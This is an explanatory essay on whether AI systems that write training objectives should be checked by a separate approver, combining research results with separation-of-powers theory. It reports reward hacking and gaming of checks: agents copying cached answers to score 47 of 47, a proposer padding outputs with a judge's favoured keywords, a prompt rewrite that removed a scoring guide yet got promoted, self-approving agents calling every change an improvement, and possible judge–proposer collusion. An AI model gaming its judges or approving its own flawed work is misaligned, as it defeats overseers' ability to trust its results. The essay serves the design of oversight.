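# Should the Component That Proposes AI Objectives Be Separate from the One That Approves Them?

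## Objectives written by language models, and who approves them

An AI system's objective is whatever its developers train it or tell it to pursue. It can be a formula that awards points, a task to practise on, a goal or a page of instructions. People used to write nearly all objectives by hand, but language models now draft many of them. These drafts are then used to train or instruct other AI systems, sometimes before a person has read them.

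The proposer is the component that drafts candidate objectives. The approver is the component or person that must accept a candidate before it takes effect. Developers do not have to separate the two, since one language model can draft an objective, judge it good and put it into effect.

### What an objective looks like

In reinforcement learning a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, so the function that awards the reward is its objective. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *R²E*, had a language model write such functions as computer code for simulated robots. For a task in which two robot hands lift a pot, the model's first attempt came to this:

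reward = 1.0 × exp(−h) + 2.0 × exp(−g / 0.1) + 0.5 × exp(−v / 0.5)

Here h is the distance from the hands to the pot's handles, g is the distance from the pot to its target position, and v is the sum of how fast the pot is moving and how fast it is spinning. Each exponential reaches its maximum of 1 when the quantity inside it is zero, so the robot gets the most reward when its hands are on the handles and the pot is still at the target. But an untouched pot is also still, so the last term gives the robot half a point for doing nothing. A later version from the same language model rewarded stillness only near the target.

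A training task written by a language model can be as short as one sentence. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) trained one language model to invent tasks for a second model, the solver, to practise on. In a text-based simulation of a household, the inventing model picked up a spoon, failed to put it in a cabinet, put it in a drawer instead, and submitted the task "Put a spoon in the drawer." The software saved the state of the room at that moment, and the solver later earned its reward by bringing the room to a matching state.

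Instructions are the loosest kind of objective that language models write. In *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied programs in which a language model rewrites an agent's standing instructions. One run began with "Solve the task." and ended with a 438-word procedure for customer service. One of its ten rules forbids transferring customers to a human merely because they ask, if the agent can still resolve the issue within policy. A company might well object to that rule. On new tasks, the procedure performed no better than the original instruction.

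### A support agent and its ticket clock

Suppose a company runs a customer-support agent and has a second language model rewrite the agent's objective as results come in. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a block of policy text at the end of an airline assistant's instructions.

The company's proposer proposes the objective "minimise the time to close a ticket". A ticket is a record that opens when a customer reports a problem and closes when the case is done. The quickest way to meet this objective is to close tickets without solving the problems, but the proposal looks sensible because customers like quick help.

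Human call centres have already tried this. ICMI's *Expert's Angle*, a column on call-centre management, describes staff whose employers judged them on how quickly they closed tickets. The staff closed tickets before checking that the problem was gone, and opened new ones when customers rang back. The average time to close fell, although problems took much longer to resolve. Staff on such a target may also pick the easy tickets, which leaves customers with the hardest problems waiting longest.

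AI products need similar definitions. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by Fin, its support agent, and counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help. This includes customers who give up in frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the case to a person. Intercom reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. This definition may be acceptable for billing, but using it as a training objective would reward the agent for frustrating customers until they give up.

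Researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines it as improving the measured objective by exploiting an omission or quirk in the measure, without improving the outcome people wanted. A system can do this without ill will. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises hard for it. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a suggestive comparison from a tool-use benchmark, in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases and a variant with additional reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

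An approver cannot avoid passing some objectives with such a gap. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) separates the proxy reward, which training optimises, from the true reward, which people care about, and cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that any non-trivial proxy has exploits. The theorem does not establish how easily training will find them. Written instructions have the same weakness, because a prompt omits requirements that its author took for granted. An approver can still refuse objectives whose gap is wide and easy to exploit, such as "minimise the time to close a ticket".

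### From proposal to training and back

The process runs in a loop. The proposer drafts one or more candidate objectives, and a check screens them for defects. An approver chooses one of those that remain. The developers then train the agent on the chosen objective, or deploy the agent with it. They measure how well the agent performs and return the results to the proposer, which drafts again.

The check on a proposed objective often covers only whether its code works, not whether it rewards the right behavior. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) uses unit tests to confirm that the generated code runs and that its output has the right shape and type. A reward for closing support tickets quickly would pass these tests, even if it led to tickets being closed with the problem unsolved.

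Approval can come before or after training. *R²E* produces 16 candidate reward functions per round, trains a simulated robot on each, and measures how well the robot then performs the task. A fixed rule then admits a candidate to a pool of five if it beats the worst function already there. Chang and colleagues can train first because a failure in simulation wastes only computing time. The support company could do the same with simulated customers. With real customers, it has to approve an objective before trying it, because a bad one would harm them during the trial.

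Organisations had to decide who should control each step of a decision long before AI existed, and constitutions that separate powers are one answer. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), the economists Fama and Jensen argued that many organisations separate the initiation and implementation of decisions from their ratification and monitoring. In the loop, drafting is initiation, selecting is ratification, training or deploying is implementation, and measuring is monitoring.

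AI developers often give the component that proposes objectives other roles as well. The prompt agent in *SePO* (2026) is told both to propose edits to another system's prompt and to select the most valuable ones. In Explorer-Zero, the model that writes the task also produces the end state used to measure success. If it misdescribes what it did, the solver learns to reach an end state that doesn't match the task. In other systems, the proposer also implements its changes by writing them directly into the live prompt.

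*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running prompt-rewriting loops on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. Wahi traced most of the failures to one component having several powers: reading its surroundings, proposing changes, judging them and applying them. In one case, agents under test had access to files containing cached results from earlier runs. They copied the expected answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract cases. The same setup scored 68.1% in a sealed environment without tools. Wahi's redesigned system assigns drafting, grading and applying changes to different components, so that none can complete a bad change alone.

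A measure can also be hidden from one component but available to another. During training, Chang and colleagues hide from the robot the performance score used to select reward functions. But every request to the language model that writes these functions includes the scores of earlier ones, so the language model can optimise the score directly even though the robot cannot.

### Selecting, vetoing, replacing

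An approver that works by selection compares several candidates and approves the best one, even when all of them are bad. If the support company's proposer offers three versions of the ticket-time objective, the approver will pick one of the three.

An approver with a veto answers yes or no to one candidate at a time. It needs a default objective that stays in force after a rejection; Wahi's system goes back to the last prompt known to work. Liu and colleagues veto training tasks with a rule-based filter, which discards a proposal if the model never submitted a final description, if the subtasks repeat one another, or if the description names an object or application that the model did not encounter while building the task. The proposer earned nothing for a rejected proposal, so it learned to meet these conditions, and the share of proposals that passed rose from about 45% to about 80% during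 training. The filter does not check whether a task is worth doing, and Liu and colleagues note that their success checks measure whether a task was completed, not whether it is safe or appropriate.

An approver goes further when it replaces a proposal. It might strike out the ticket-time objective and write "minimise the time until the customer confirms that the problem is solved". This objective is better, but an agent could game it by pestering customers for the confirmation. The approver has also become a proposer, and no separate approver has reviewed its draft. How far an approver may go depends on its jurisdiction, the set of grounds on which it may reject or replace a proposal.

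Whoever writes the options keeps considerable influence even when the approver has a strong veto. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) distinguishes "selection power", the power to generate, filter, rank and frame options, from the choice among them. Selection power covers much of what a proposer does. A system can omit valid options that do not suit its goal, even if every option it presents passes every rule. If the support company's proposer never drafts an objective about solved problems, the approver cannot obtain one by vetoing other objectives.

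### Judges, fixed rules and people

A language-model judge is a language model that approves objectives or advises the approver. It can read an objective for its meaning, and might well notice that rewarding fast ticket closure encourages closing cases unsolved. It also makes mistakes that a proposer can exploit. One judge in Wahi's system gave four points out of five to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it praised the error handling as defensive. In another case, the proposer found that the judge favoured certain keywords and told the agent to pad each explanation with them. The score for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent found defects no more precisely than before. When the proposer and judge are both language models, they may also make the same mistakes without coordinating (shared errors) or act together against the interest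 that the judge should protect (collusion).

A non-learned selector decides by rules or code that people fixed in advance. It uses no trained weights, so persuasive wording does not help a proposal. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which language models build AI agents, scores an airline reservations agent this way. The final bookings database must exactly match the one that a set of reference actions produces, and the agent must have told the customer every required fact. A language-model judge also rates compliance with airline policy, but its rating has zero weight, so its errors cannot distort the score. However, a policy breach does not lower the score if the agent meets both requirements.

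The strictest fixed checkers are formal verifiers, programs that check whether code provably meets a specification. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses one because a model in training can exploit an imperfect checker, and that exploitation corrupts the training. But a formal verifier needs a formal specification, and few people could write one for good customer support.

A human approver can draw on knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as what customers complained about last year. But people are slow, and a loop that drafts 16 candidates a round will soon produce more than they can review.

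Designers can combine mechanical checks with a language-model judge. In Wahi's system, a change to the prompt takes effect only if it passes a set of mechanical checks and a language-model judge approves it, so the judge's approval cannot override a failed check. The change then stays only if the pass rate on a set of training cases has not fallen. For contract work with free-form answers, a language-model judge also decides whether each case passes, so the fixed comparison of pass rates depends on that judge's verdicts.

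A fixed rule also carries its author's oversights. In an early version of Wahi's system, a language model was rewriting the prompt for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. Without the guide, the judge returned text with no ratings, and the surrounding software silently filled in a 3 for everything. The 3s happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the selector promoted the prompt with the placeholder. Each part worked as its author had specified, and only a human audit caught the problem.

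The support company could make a similar mistake with a rule such as "approve any objective that shortens tickets without raising complaints". Whoever wrote it assumed that unhappy customers complain, but many leave instead. A fixed rule still relies on human judgement, but someone made that judgement earlier, without seeing the current proposal. The company does gain a rule that anyone can read and that the proposer's arguments cannot change.

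### What a separate approver has to show

A separate approver should be compared with letting the proposer decide. The comparison should count the bad objectives the approver stops that would otherwise have taken effect, and the good ones it loses. Rejecting a draft that the proposer would have dropped anyway does not count as a benefit. Passing an objective that should have failed is a false approval. An approver that passes nearly everything is rubber-stamping, and its approval is weak evidence of an objective's quality.

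A stricter approval rule accepts fewer false improvements but also rejects some real ones, and Zhou and colleagues quantified this trade-off. They studied loops that test rewritten instructions on at most 30 tasks and keep a version that scores better than its predecessor. Chance alone often produces a better score. A rule that accepts any candidate with a better score in one run accepts an identical copy of the old instructions 24 to 41% of the time. In simulation, requiring the candidate to win again in a second run cut that rate to between 6 and 17%. The stricter rule kept 55 to 94% of the edits that truly solved two more tasks.

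If 20 of 100 proposals are improvements of that size and the other 80 change nothing, the looser rule would pass about 19 to 33 of the useless ones, and the stricter rule would pass about 5 to 14. The stricter rule would also reject 1 to 9 of the 20 improvements. Whether it is the better rule depends on how bad it is to approve a useless change compared with rejecting an improvement.

Those figures concern luck, which a second run can correct for. A second run would not help if the company measures how quickly tickets are closed, because an agent that closes them unsolved will win again.

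## Deciding whether a separate approver would add anything

A separate approver may help no more than running the proposing model a second time. If the support company's approver also favours closing tickets quickly, it will approve "minimise the time to close a ticket" as readily as the model that wrote it. Political theorists have argued since the seventeenth century about when dividing a government's powers makes it safer, and their arguments help a designer judge whether an approver is worth building.

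### Separating functions, dividing power, checking power

In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes principles that people often confuse. Separation of functions gives different kinds of work, such as making laws and judging cases, to different bodies. Division of power keeps any one person or body from holding too much power, whatever kind of work they do. Checks and balances require one body's agreement before another can act.

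A company can separate functions, create a check, or divide power without doing the other two. If one model drafts objectives and another grades them, but every draft takes effect whatever its grade, the company has separated functions without creating a check. If three models each write and apply objectives for a different product, the company has divided power but not separated functions.

A separate approver with a veto splits proposing from approving and provides a check on the proposer. It only partly divides power, because the proposer still controls which drafts the approver sees. If one team trains both components and can change either at will, that team keeps most of the power.

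Waldron thinks separating functions has value even when it doesn't act as a check on anyone, because it makes a decision pass through distinct steps, each with its own standards, before it takes effect. His example is the Diplock courts of Northern Ireland, where judges often tried criminal cases without juries during the Troubles. A careful judge in these courts gave himself the directions he would have given a jury, then made findings of fact, and considered the sentence only after a guilty verdict.

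A single language model can work in a similar way if developers make it draft an objective and then review the draft against written criteria. This takes little extra work and may catch careless drafts. But Waldron thinks separation "in thought" is not enough by itself, and he notes that someone who holds all the powers can easily start blurring them again. He thinks the constitutional tradition was wise to insist on separate institutions and staff.

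### Montesquieu and Madison

The best-known argument for separate institutions is the French jurist Montesquieu's. In Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he wrote that "there is no liberty" where one person or body both makes the laws and executes them. He feared that a ruler who made tyrannical laws would also execute them tyrannically. He also held that "power must check power", and wanted the executive to be able to stop the legislature's projects.

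Waldron complains that Montesquieu asserts the danger without explaining why a law's author would apply it more harshly than someone else would. Waldron finds a better argument in John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Lawmakers who must live under their own laws have a reason to make them bearable, but they lose that reason if they also control enforcement, because they can then exempt themselves.

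Only half of Locke's argument applies to AI objectives. An objective affects the customers, not the component that wrote it. But a component that both sets a goal and judges whether it was met can still approve its own mistakes, as the task-writing model in Explorer-Zero could.

James Madison took up Montesquieu's maxim in Federalist 47, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution. He called the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "the very definition of tyranny", but argued that Montesquieu had not demanded complete separation. One branch could have some part in another's work, as when a president vetoes a bill, so long as the same people did not hold the whole of both powers.

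Federalist 48 adds that written boundaries are not enough to keep each branch of government within its powers. Madison called them "parchment barriers" and thought an ambitious legislature would override them. His remedy, in Federalist 51, was to give the officials of each branch the "constitutional means and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are powers such as the veto. The motive is ambition, because officials who wanted to keep their own power would defend their branch.

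An approver needs both the means to block an objective and a reason to do so. The judge in AppSci-Bench lacks the means because its judgment has zero weight. An approver that has a veto but no reason to use it will approve whatever it is given. In both cases, an organisation chart would still show the proposer and approver as separate.

### A budget in two stages

The economists Persson, Roland and Tabellini (1997) later modeled Madison's condition in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability*. They start from the premise that elections alone do not stop politicians from abusing office. In their model, checks and balances help voters when the executive and the legislature have conflicting interests and must both agree on policy, because each body then has a reason to resist the other and the power to do so.

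Their best-known example splits a budget into a decision on taxes and a decision on spending. *Economic Policy under Representative Democracy* (Acemoglu, 2017) sets out a version with three legislators. The formulas in that version give round numbers if a payoff next year is worth 75% of the same payoff today.

Three groups of citizens each earn 1 a year, so the government can raise at most 3. Each group elects one legislator. The legislators decide on taxes, public goods and payments to particular groups. They can also keep some of the money for themselves, and economists call this money rents. Voters re-elect a legislator who leaves them well enough off.

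Suppose first that one legislator proposes the whole budget and needs one other vote to pass it. The pair could take all 3 and lose office. To prevent this, voters have to let them keep enough to make staying in office at least as good. A legislator who stays expects a third of each year's rents. If rents are 1 a year, that income, starting next year, is worth 1 today to each legislator, or 2 to the pair. Voters must therefore allow the pair another 1 now to match the 3 they could take. The government taxes the full 3, the politicians keep 1, and 2 goes back to citizens.

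Now suppose one legislator proposes the tax and a different one proposes how to spend it. Each proposal still needs another legislator's vote. The tax proposer's voters gain nothing from high taxes, because someone else will decide where the money goes. They therefore re-elect the tax proposer only for keeping taxes down.

They cannot push the tax rate below one half, because the tax proposer would then do better to tax everything and hope to be the ally whose vote the spending proposer must buy. That gamble is worth 0.5, since the tax proposer has a one in two chance of being paid 1 for the vote. Staying in office is also worth 0.5 when the tax rate is one half, because rents are then 0.5 a year, but it is worth less at any lower rate.

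If revenue is 1.5, the spending proposer and an ally can grab at most that much. Staying in office is worth 1 to the pair, so voters need to let them take only 0.5.

| | One proposer for the whole budget | Separate proposers for tax and spending |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 3 | 1.5 |
| Rents | 1 | 0.5 |
| Public goods and payments to citizens | 2 | 1 |
| Income that citizens keep after tax | 0 | 1.5 |

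In money terms, citizens end up with 2.5 instead of 2. But public goods are already too scarce with one proposer, and Acemoglu notes that the shortfall grows when taxes and spending are split.

The arrangement works because the person who limits the money gets no say in spending it. A similar AI approver would decide what an objective may reward before seeing a draft, and would gain nothing when a draft passed. Voters in the model can also still dismiss everyone. Stephenson and Nzelibe (2010), in *Political Accountability Under Alternative Institutional Regimes*, find that voters rely less on the blunt threat of dismissal when government has internal checks, but still use it. Likewise, after adding an approver, the support company would still have to watch what happens to customers.

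### When separation makes things worse

An earlier version of the theory, Persson, Roland and Tabellini's *Separation of Powers and Accountability* (1996), warns that badly designed separation can harm voters by creating a "common pool" problem, in which several bodies draw on the same resource and none bears the full cost of what it takes.

In *Partisan Politics and Political Agency* (Persson 2020), electoral accountability centres on an official's choice between holding back to be re-elected and taking everything now and losing office. Suppose, for example, that one official controls 3 a year. With the same discount as before, an income of r every year, starting now, is worth 4r. Voters must therefore allow the official 0.75 a year, because 4 × 0.75 equals the 3 the official could take now.

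In the next case, two officials have access to the same 3, and neither needs the other's consent. Each can grab whatever the other leaves, which is 3 − r. Voters must now allow each official an r that satisfies 4r = 3 − r, which is 0.6, so the total loss rises from 0.75 to 1.2. The officials' interests conflict, since each wants the money the other takes, but neither can stop the other.

Two components that can both write into the same objective create a similar problem. For example, one model might add instructions for the support agent to reduce refunds, while another adds instructions to offer upgrades. Both use up customers' patience. Each addition may seem small on its own, but customers face a long argument followed by a sales pitch. A single model writing all the instructions would at least have to weigh the two demands against each other. Requiring both components to consent to every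 addition would prevent either from adding instructions freely, but each might still approve the other's additions in exchange for approval of its own.

### When one party holds both branches

In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argue that officials defend their party and not, as Madison expected, their own branch. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, Congress has the means to check the president but little motive. They point out that a single party had controlled the government more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*.

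The political scientist Lee Drutman explains in *There is no separation of powers without divided government* (2018) that the president defines the party's brand, and members of Congress from that party win or lose with it. They therefore have a strong interest in going easy on the president.

Levinson and Pildes do not expect courts to check a president whose party also controls Congress. Judges tend to uphold what a president does with Congress's authorisation, or even its silent acquiescence, and such a president has both. Strong independent judicial review, they write, "may be possible only when least necessary". One of their remedies is to give the minority party, which has a motive to check the president, oversight tools such as the subpoena.

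The law professor Cass Sunstein praised the article but thought parts of it were overstated. He cited Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried to protect Congress's power under a Republican president. The example gives his criticism little support, since he conceded that Specter had no notable success.

Forteza and Pereyra (2021) give a stronger reply in *Separation of powers with ideological parties*, which puts parties into a formal model. They find that checks and balances still benefit a majority of voters where politics is highly polarised and elections are uncompetitive, because checks help discipline politicians and select better ones. They also find that checks can hurt voters if most rents go undetected and reform is not a pressing issue. So parties do not make checks useless in general, but a theoretical model cannot establish how often real governments meet the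 conditions under which checks help.

Stephen Gardbaum, in a paper whose abstract appears on the Election Law Blog, argues that political parties can link branches of government that a constitution separates, and can also create divisions within a branch. In a coalition government, for example, the parties sharing a cabinet may watch each other closely. Waldron accepts that collusion within a party can undermine separation, but he concludes that separation is insufficient, not unnecessary. These arguments imply that a designer can't tell whether anyone will resist just by knowing who holds which job.

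### Two models with a common origin

Officials in the same political party have a common interest, because they win and lose together, and often a common outlook. A language model that proposes objectives and one that approves them can also share interests and an outlook.

Two models have the same incentives when developers train or select both by the same score. Suppose the company tunes its approver to pass objectives that later improve the monthly count of closed tickets. Training then favours an approver that passes exactly the objectives the proposer learns to write. Buying the two models from different developers would not solve this.

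The proposer and approver share an outlook when they come from the same underlying model or learned from similar data. Telling such an approver to be strict may make it reject more drafts without helping it notice flaws that the proposer missed. It would tend to catch the drafts that the proposer would have rejected on a second reading and pass the ones that the proposer misjudges. The approver is then most independent where the company needs it least, which is the problem Levinson and Pildes see in the courts.

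Unlike party members, who know which side they are on and show it in speeches and votes, two models can pass the same bad objective without any loyalty or communication. A search of their messages would then find nothing, so the company has to compare their mistakes instead.

### What a fixed rule has in place of ambition

Madison relied on ambition to make officials use their powers, because they can choose not to. A president may sign a bill he ought to veto, perhaps because his party wants it. A non-learned selector, a program that compares a draft with a written condition, has no ambition, but it doesn't need any because it rejects every draft that fails the condition.

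That may even be an advantage, because with a fixed rule nobody has to guess at the approver's motives. *Separation of Powers Metatheory*, a review essay in the *Columbia Law Review*, observes that theories of separated powers differ on what motivates officials: the law, partisan ambition, loyalty to an institution or the defence of turf. It cites Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who think Madison was wrong to assume that personal ambition would lead officials to support their own institution.

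Madison expected ambition to provide opposition, but here it has to come from what the approval rule measures. If the proposer aims to close tickets faster, a rule that passes any objective that does so in simulation shares that aim and checks nothing, however reliably the software applies it. The rule could instead reject any objective under which more simulated customers return with the same problem, which would catch objectives that close tickets faster by leaving problems unsolved.

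The people who maintain the rule still have ambitions of their own, and they can edit it, add exceptions or switch it off. If a maintainer's bonus depends on closing tickets quickly, that person has a personal interest in weakening the rule, which is the problem Madison was concerned with. He would have wanted the maintainer to have a reason to defend the rule and enough job security to do so.

An official who guards his branch's power looks out for new kinds of intrusion, including ones nobody listed when the constitution was written, while a fixed rule tests only for what its author foresaw. For example, the rule about returning customers would pass an objective that rewards the agent for making it hard to return.

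The analogy also depends on whether the proposer behaves like the politicians in these models, who want rents and will exploit any opening. A proposer can behave this way if training rewards it for getting drafts approved, as in Explorer-Zero. A proposer that never trains against its approver may make mistakes without trying to exploit anything. In that case a check can still be worthwhile, but only if it catches errors.

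In *Optimal checks and balances under policy uncertainty*, Gratton and Morelli (2022) analyse how checks lead a government to adopt fewer bad policies but miss more good ones. They conclude that checks are always desirable when the effects of reforms are hard to evaluate and politicians face little accountability. Checks are less attractive when accountability is high and politicians are of middling competence. By analogy, an approver is most useful when the company would be slow to discover that an objective was harming customers, and less useful when the company can detect the harm within hours and restore the old objective.

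### What to check before separating

A designer can use these arguments before building anything. The conditions below apply whether the approver is a language-model judge, a fixed rule or a person.

1. No objective takes effect without the approver's consent. Stephenson and Nzelibe distinguish mandatory checks from opt-in checks, under which a president may ask Congress or act alone. A proposer that can choose when to ask for approval faces only an opt-in check. The designer should trace every path by which text can reach the agent's instructions, including emergency fixes.

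2. The approver's standard conflicts with the proposer's on the objectives that would do harm. The designer can write down a few such objectives, starting with the ticket clock, and work out what the approver would do with each. If it would pass them all for the same reasons as the proposer, a second component adds only delay.

3. Nothing ties the approver's success to the proposer's. They should not have the same training score or the same manager's target, and preferably not the same underlying model.

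4. The company can live with the default. In Persson's account of legislative bargaining, a proposer needs to offer an ally only as much as the ally would get if the proposal failed. If a rejection takes the support agent offline, almost any objective will look better than none, and the approver will be under pressure to accept it.

5. The approver cannot add demands of its own without consent. Otherwise the company may create a common pool in which two components spend the same customers' patience.

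6. The harm from bad objectives outweighs the good ones lost and the time spent on review. A company that can try each objective safely in simulation may find that measuring the results protects it better than another opinion on the draft.

The first two conditions are Madison's means and motive, and meeting the others does not make up for failing either of these. A company that cannot meet both would do better to keep one model, have it review each draft as a Diplock judge reviewed a case, and spend the money it saves on monitoring how the agent affects customers.

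## Choosing a design: who proposes and who selects

A company can let the proposing model approve its own drafts, ask a second language model to judge them, rank them by a fixed score, or combine fixed checks with a model's advice and a person's consent. These designs differ in cost, but they differ more in the information the approver has. An approver that only reads a draft can judge whether it sounds sensible, but finding out how the objective affects customers requires measurement.

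### One model proposes and approves

Letting one model both propose and approve objectives is quick, takes few resources, and leaves no second component to maintain. This design may be enough for a developer who will see the results within minutes and can undo them.

Experiments on self-approval give little reason to trust an agent to approve its own objectives. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) gave a language-model agent a small website and asked it to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle, the agent changed the site and an approver decided whether to keep the change. A program that the agent could not access simulated visitors and counted signups before and after each change. The study compared three approvers: the agent itself, a stronger language model, and the simulator's count. Each was tested in three runs of six changes. The agent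 proposed website edits rather than objectives, but the approver's problem is similar because the text of an edit doesn't show how it will affect signups.

The agent described every one of its changes as an improvement, so under self-approval all 18 took effect, although 10 of them lowered signups. In one run, signups rose from 33 to 104 over the first three changes, as the agent removed needless steps and wrote a clearer landing page. It then followed standard marketing advice by adding a line about other customers, an email field and a testimonial, and signups fell to 91.

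Self-approval did no harm in that run until the agent had used up the obvious improvements, so a company that tries it for a few rounds could easily conclude that it works.

A model left to choose its own goals may also choose easy ones. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 175 people in a game about brewing potions. In each round, the player was free to choose any of six potions, guessed its recipe of two or four ingredients, and learned whether the guess was right. After 144 rounds, players took a surprise test on all six recipes.

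People picked the easier, two-ingredient potions 61% of the time. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 32B picked them more often, and most of the models were also more likely than people to pick the same potion twice in a row. GPT-5 and Qwen3 kept making potions they already knew. They brewed more potions successfully than people did during the game, but their scores dropped in the surprise test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, picked the easier potions about as often as people did and got nearly every recipe right in the test.

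These models date from 2025, and a potion game is very different from customer support. Molinaro and colleagues also point out that matching human choices of goal is not always desirable. Still, a support model that sets and approves its own goals could behave like GPT-5 in the game. It might choose "answer password questions correctly" every month and report steady success while leaving the hard cases unaddressed.

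### A second language model judges

A second model can object to a draft for reasons that nobody wrote down in advance. Park and Choi gave the judge in their experiment every advantage they could except the signup count. It was a stronger model than the agent, and it read the full text of the site, each change and its own past verdicts. They instructed it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions.

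| Approver | Unhelpful changes approved | Improvements rejected | Average signups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 10 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 76.7 |
| A stronger language model | 4 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 |

All runs started from an average of 33.3 signups. The perfect record in the last row is expected, because the same count was used to make the decisions and to grade them. The judge was clearly better than self-approval, but it approved four harmful changes and blocked three good ones.

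The judge's reasons were plausible even when it was wrong. It approved a redesigned header with bullet points because the page looked cleaner, but signups fell by 23 because the page had become heavier. The judge could have worked out the size of the page, but not how much that size would reduce signups among the simulated visitors.

Park and Choi then gave the judge a task with written requirements, such as a form, exactly three steps and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no mistakes on that task. The self-approving agent still did badly, and half of the changes it approved achieved nothing. A judge is therefore a reasonable choice for conditions it can check in the draft itself, such as "the agent must not earn reward for closing a ticket before the customer replies", but a weaker choice for predicting what an objective will do.

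One of the judge's three rejections that were scored as errors may have been correct. The agent proposed removing the step in which new users confirm their email address, and the judge rejected this on the grounds that it would only add unverified signups. The simulator counted seven more signups, so it scored the rejection as an error. Many companies would also reject the change. Unlike a program that only computes a score, a language model can detect when the score no longer measures what people wanted.

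A judge needs to act on the problems it notices rather than defer to the proposer. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested agents on health-insurance cases in which a software tool recommended submitting a request although the file contained a reason not to. One leading model overrode the tool every time. Another followed it every time, even when its instructions explicitly permitted it to disagree. A proposer's confident draft is a similar recommendation, so a company should test a prospective judge on bad drafts that come with strong endorsements. The company also needs to check whether the judge and the proposer make the same mistakes.

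### A fixed score ranks the candidates

The best-known system that selects objectives by a fixed score is *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which writes reward functions for simulated robots. Researchers had mostly written such functions by trial and error. Many robot tasks have an obvious measure of success, such as whether the robot opened the door, but a robot that moves at random may never open the door and so never learn from that measure. It also needs a reward for partial progress.

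Eureka keeps the obvious measure for choosing among reward functions and has a language model write the functions themselves. It works as follows.

1. People supply a short description of the task, the simulator's source code without any reward function, and a task score F. F takes a trained robot and returns a number, such as its success rate.
2. The language model, GPT-4, writes 16 reward functions as code.
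3. The software trains a robot on each function that runs, and computes F for each trained robot.
4. The function whose robot has the highest F wins the round. If it also beats the winners of earlier rounds, it becomes the overall winner.
5. The software writes a report on the round's winner. The report lists the task score and the value of each term of the reward at several points during training. GPT-4 receives the report with the winning code and writes 16 new versions.

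For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the search five times, and each search had five rounds of 16 candidates, which makes 400 candidates in total.

The Eureka paper compares the system's reward functions with those written by the researchers who designed the tasks, across 29 tasks and ten kinds of robot. It reports that Eureka outperformed these experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, since Eureka matched or beat the experts on all nine tasks in one set and on 15 of 20 in the other. Two rounds of 16 functions, with the first round's results returned to GPT-4, produced better rewards than 32 functions written at once.

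Some of the winning reward functions were negatively correlated with the experts' functions: they tended to give high reward where the experts' functions gave low reward. An expert who only read the code might well have rejected them. This is a reason to select reward functions by their results, at least in a simulator.

F, not GPT-4, determined the winner in this design, and no comment in GPT-4's code could improve a robot's score. But Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not match what people want, and they also tried a version in which a person watched a simulated humanoid run and described in words what to change. They then showed 20 people videos of this humanoid and of one trained on Eureka's original reward. A large majority preferred the one trained with human feedback, which ran a little slower but had a more stable gait, so a selector that measured only speed would have picked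 the other.

Like the system of Chang and colleagues, Eureka shows the proposer the score it has to beat. It is unclear how much performance a designer loses by withholding that score. When Ma and colleagues removed details about each reward term and returned only the task score, average performance on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Park and Choi went further and told their agent only whether a change had been accepted, which depended on the simulator's count. Signups still reached 110.0, compared with 113.0 when the agent saw the numbers. That comparison rests on three runs of each version, but withholding the score is easy to try.

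### When a language model writes the score

Eureka needs people to write F, which is difficult for a goal like good customer support. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* describes LEARN-Opt, a system that gives this job to language models too. One model reads the task description and plans how to measure success. Another turns the plan into code that measures each trained robot and ranks the candidates. The system builds three of these "analysers", which choose a candidate by majority vote. The analysers are fixed rules, since they do not change during the search, but a language model decided what they measure.

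The researchers ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five simulated tasks, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano. LEARN-Opt's best run was about as good as Eureka's, or better. The average run of either system generally did worse than the reward function that came with the simulator.

Human-written measures made LEARN-Opt more consistent on some tasks. For a four-legged robot that had to run fast, the standard reward gave an average speed of 7.04. LEARN-Opt averaged 5.30 over its ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.50. When a human-written measure of speed replaced the vote, the average rose to 7.01 and the standard deviation fell to 0.41. A human-written measure also helped with a flying robot, but it made little difference on two other tasks and made the average worse for balancing a pole.

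LEARN-Opt's good results also depend on picking the best of ten runs, which the researchers did using human-written measures. A company without such measures would have ten reward functions and no reliable way to find the good one. The vote saves people work during the search, but someone still has to decide what counts as success before the company can trust the result.

### Scores taken too early, and candidates worse than the default

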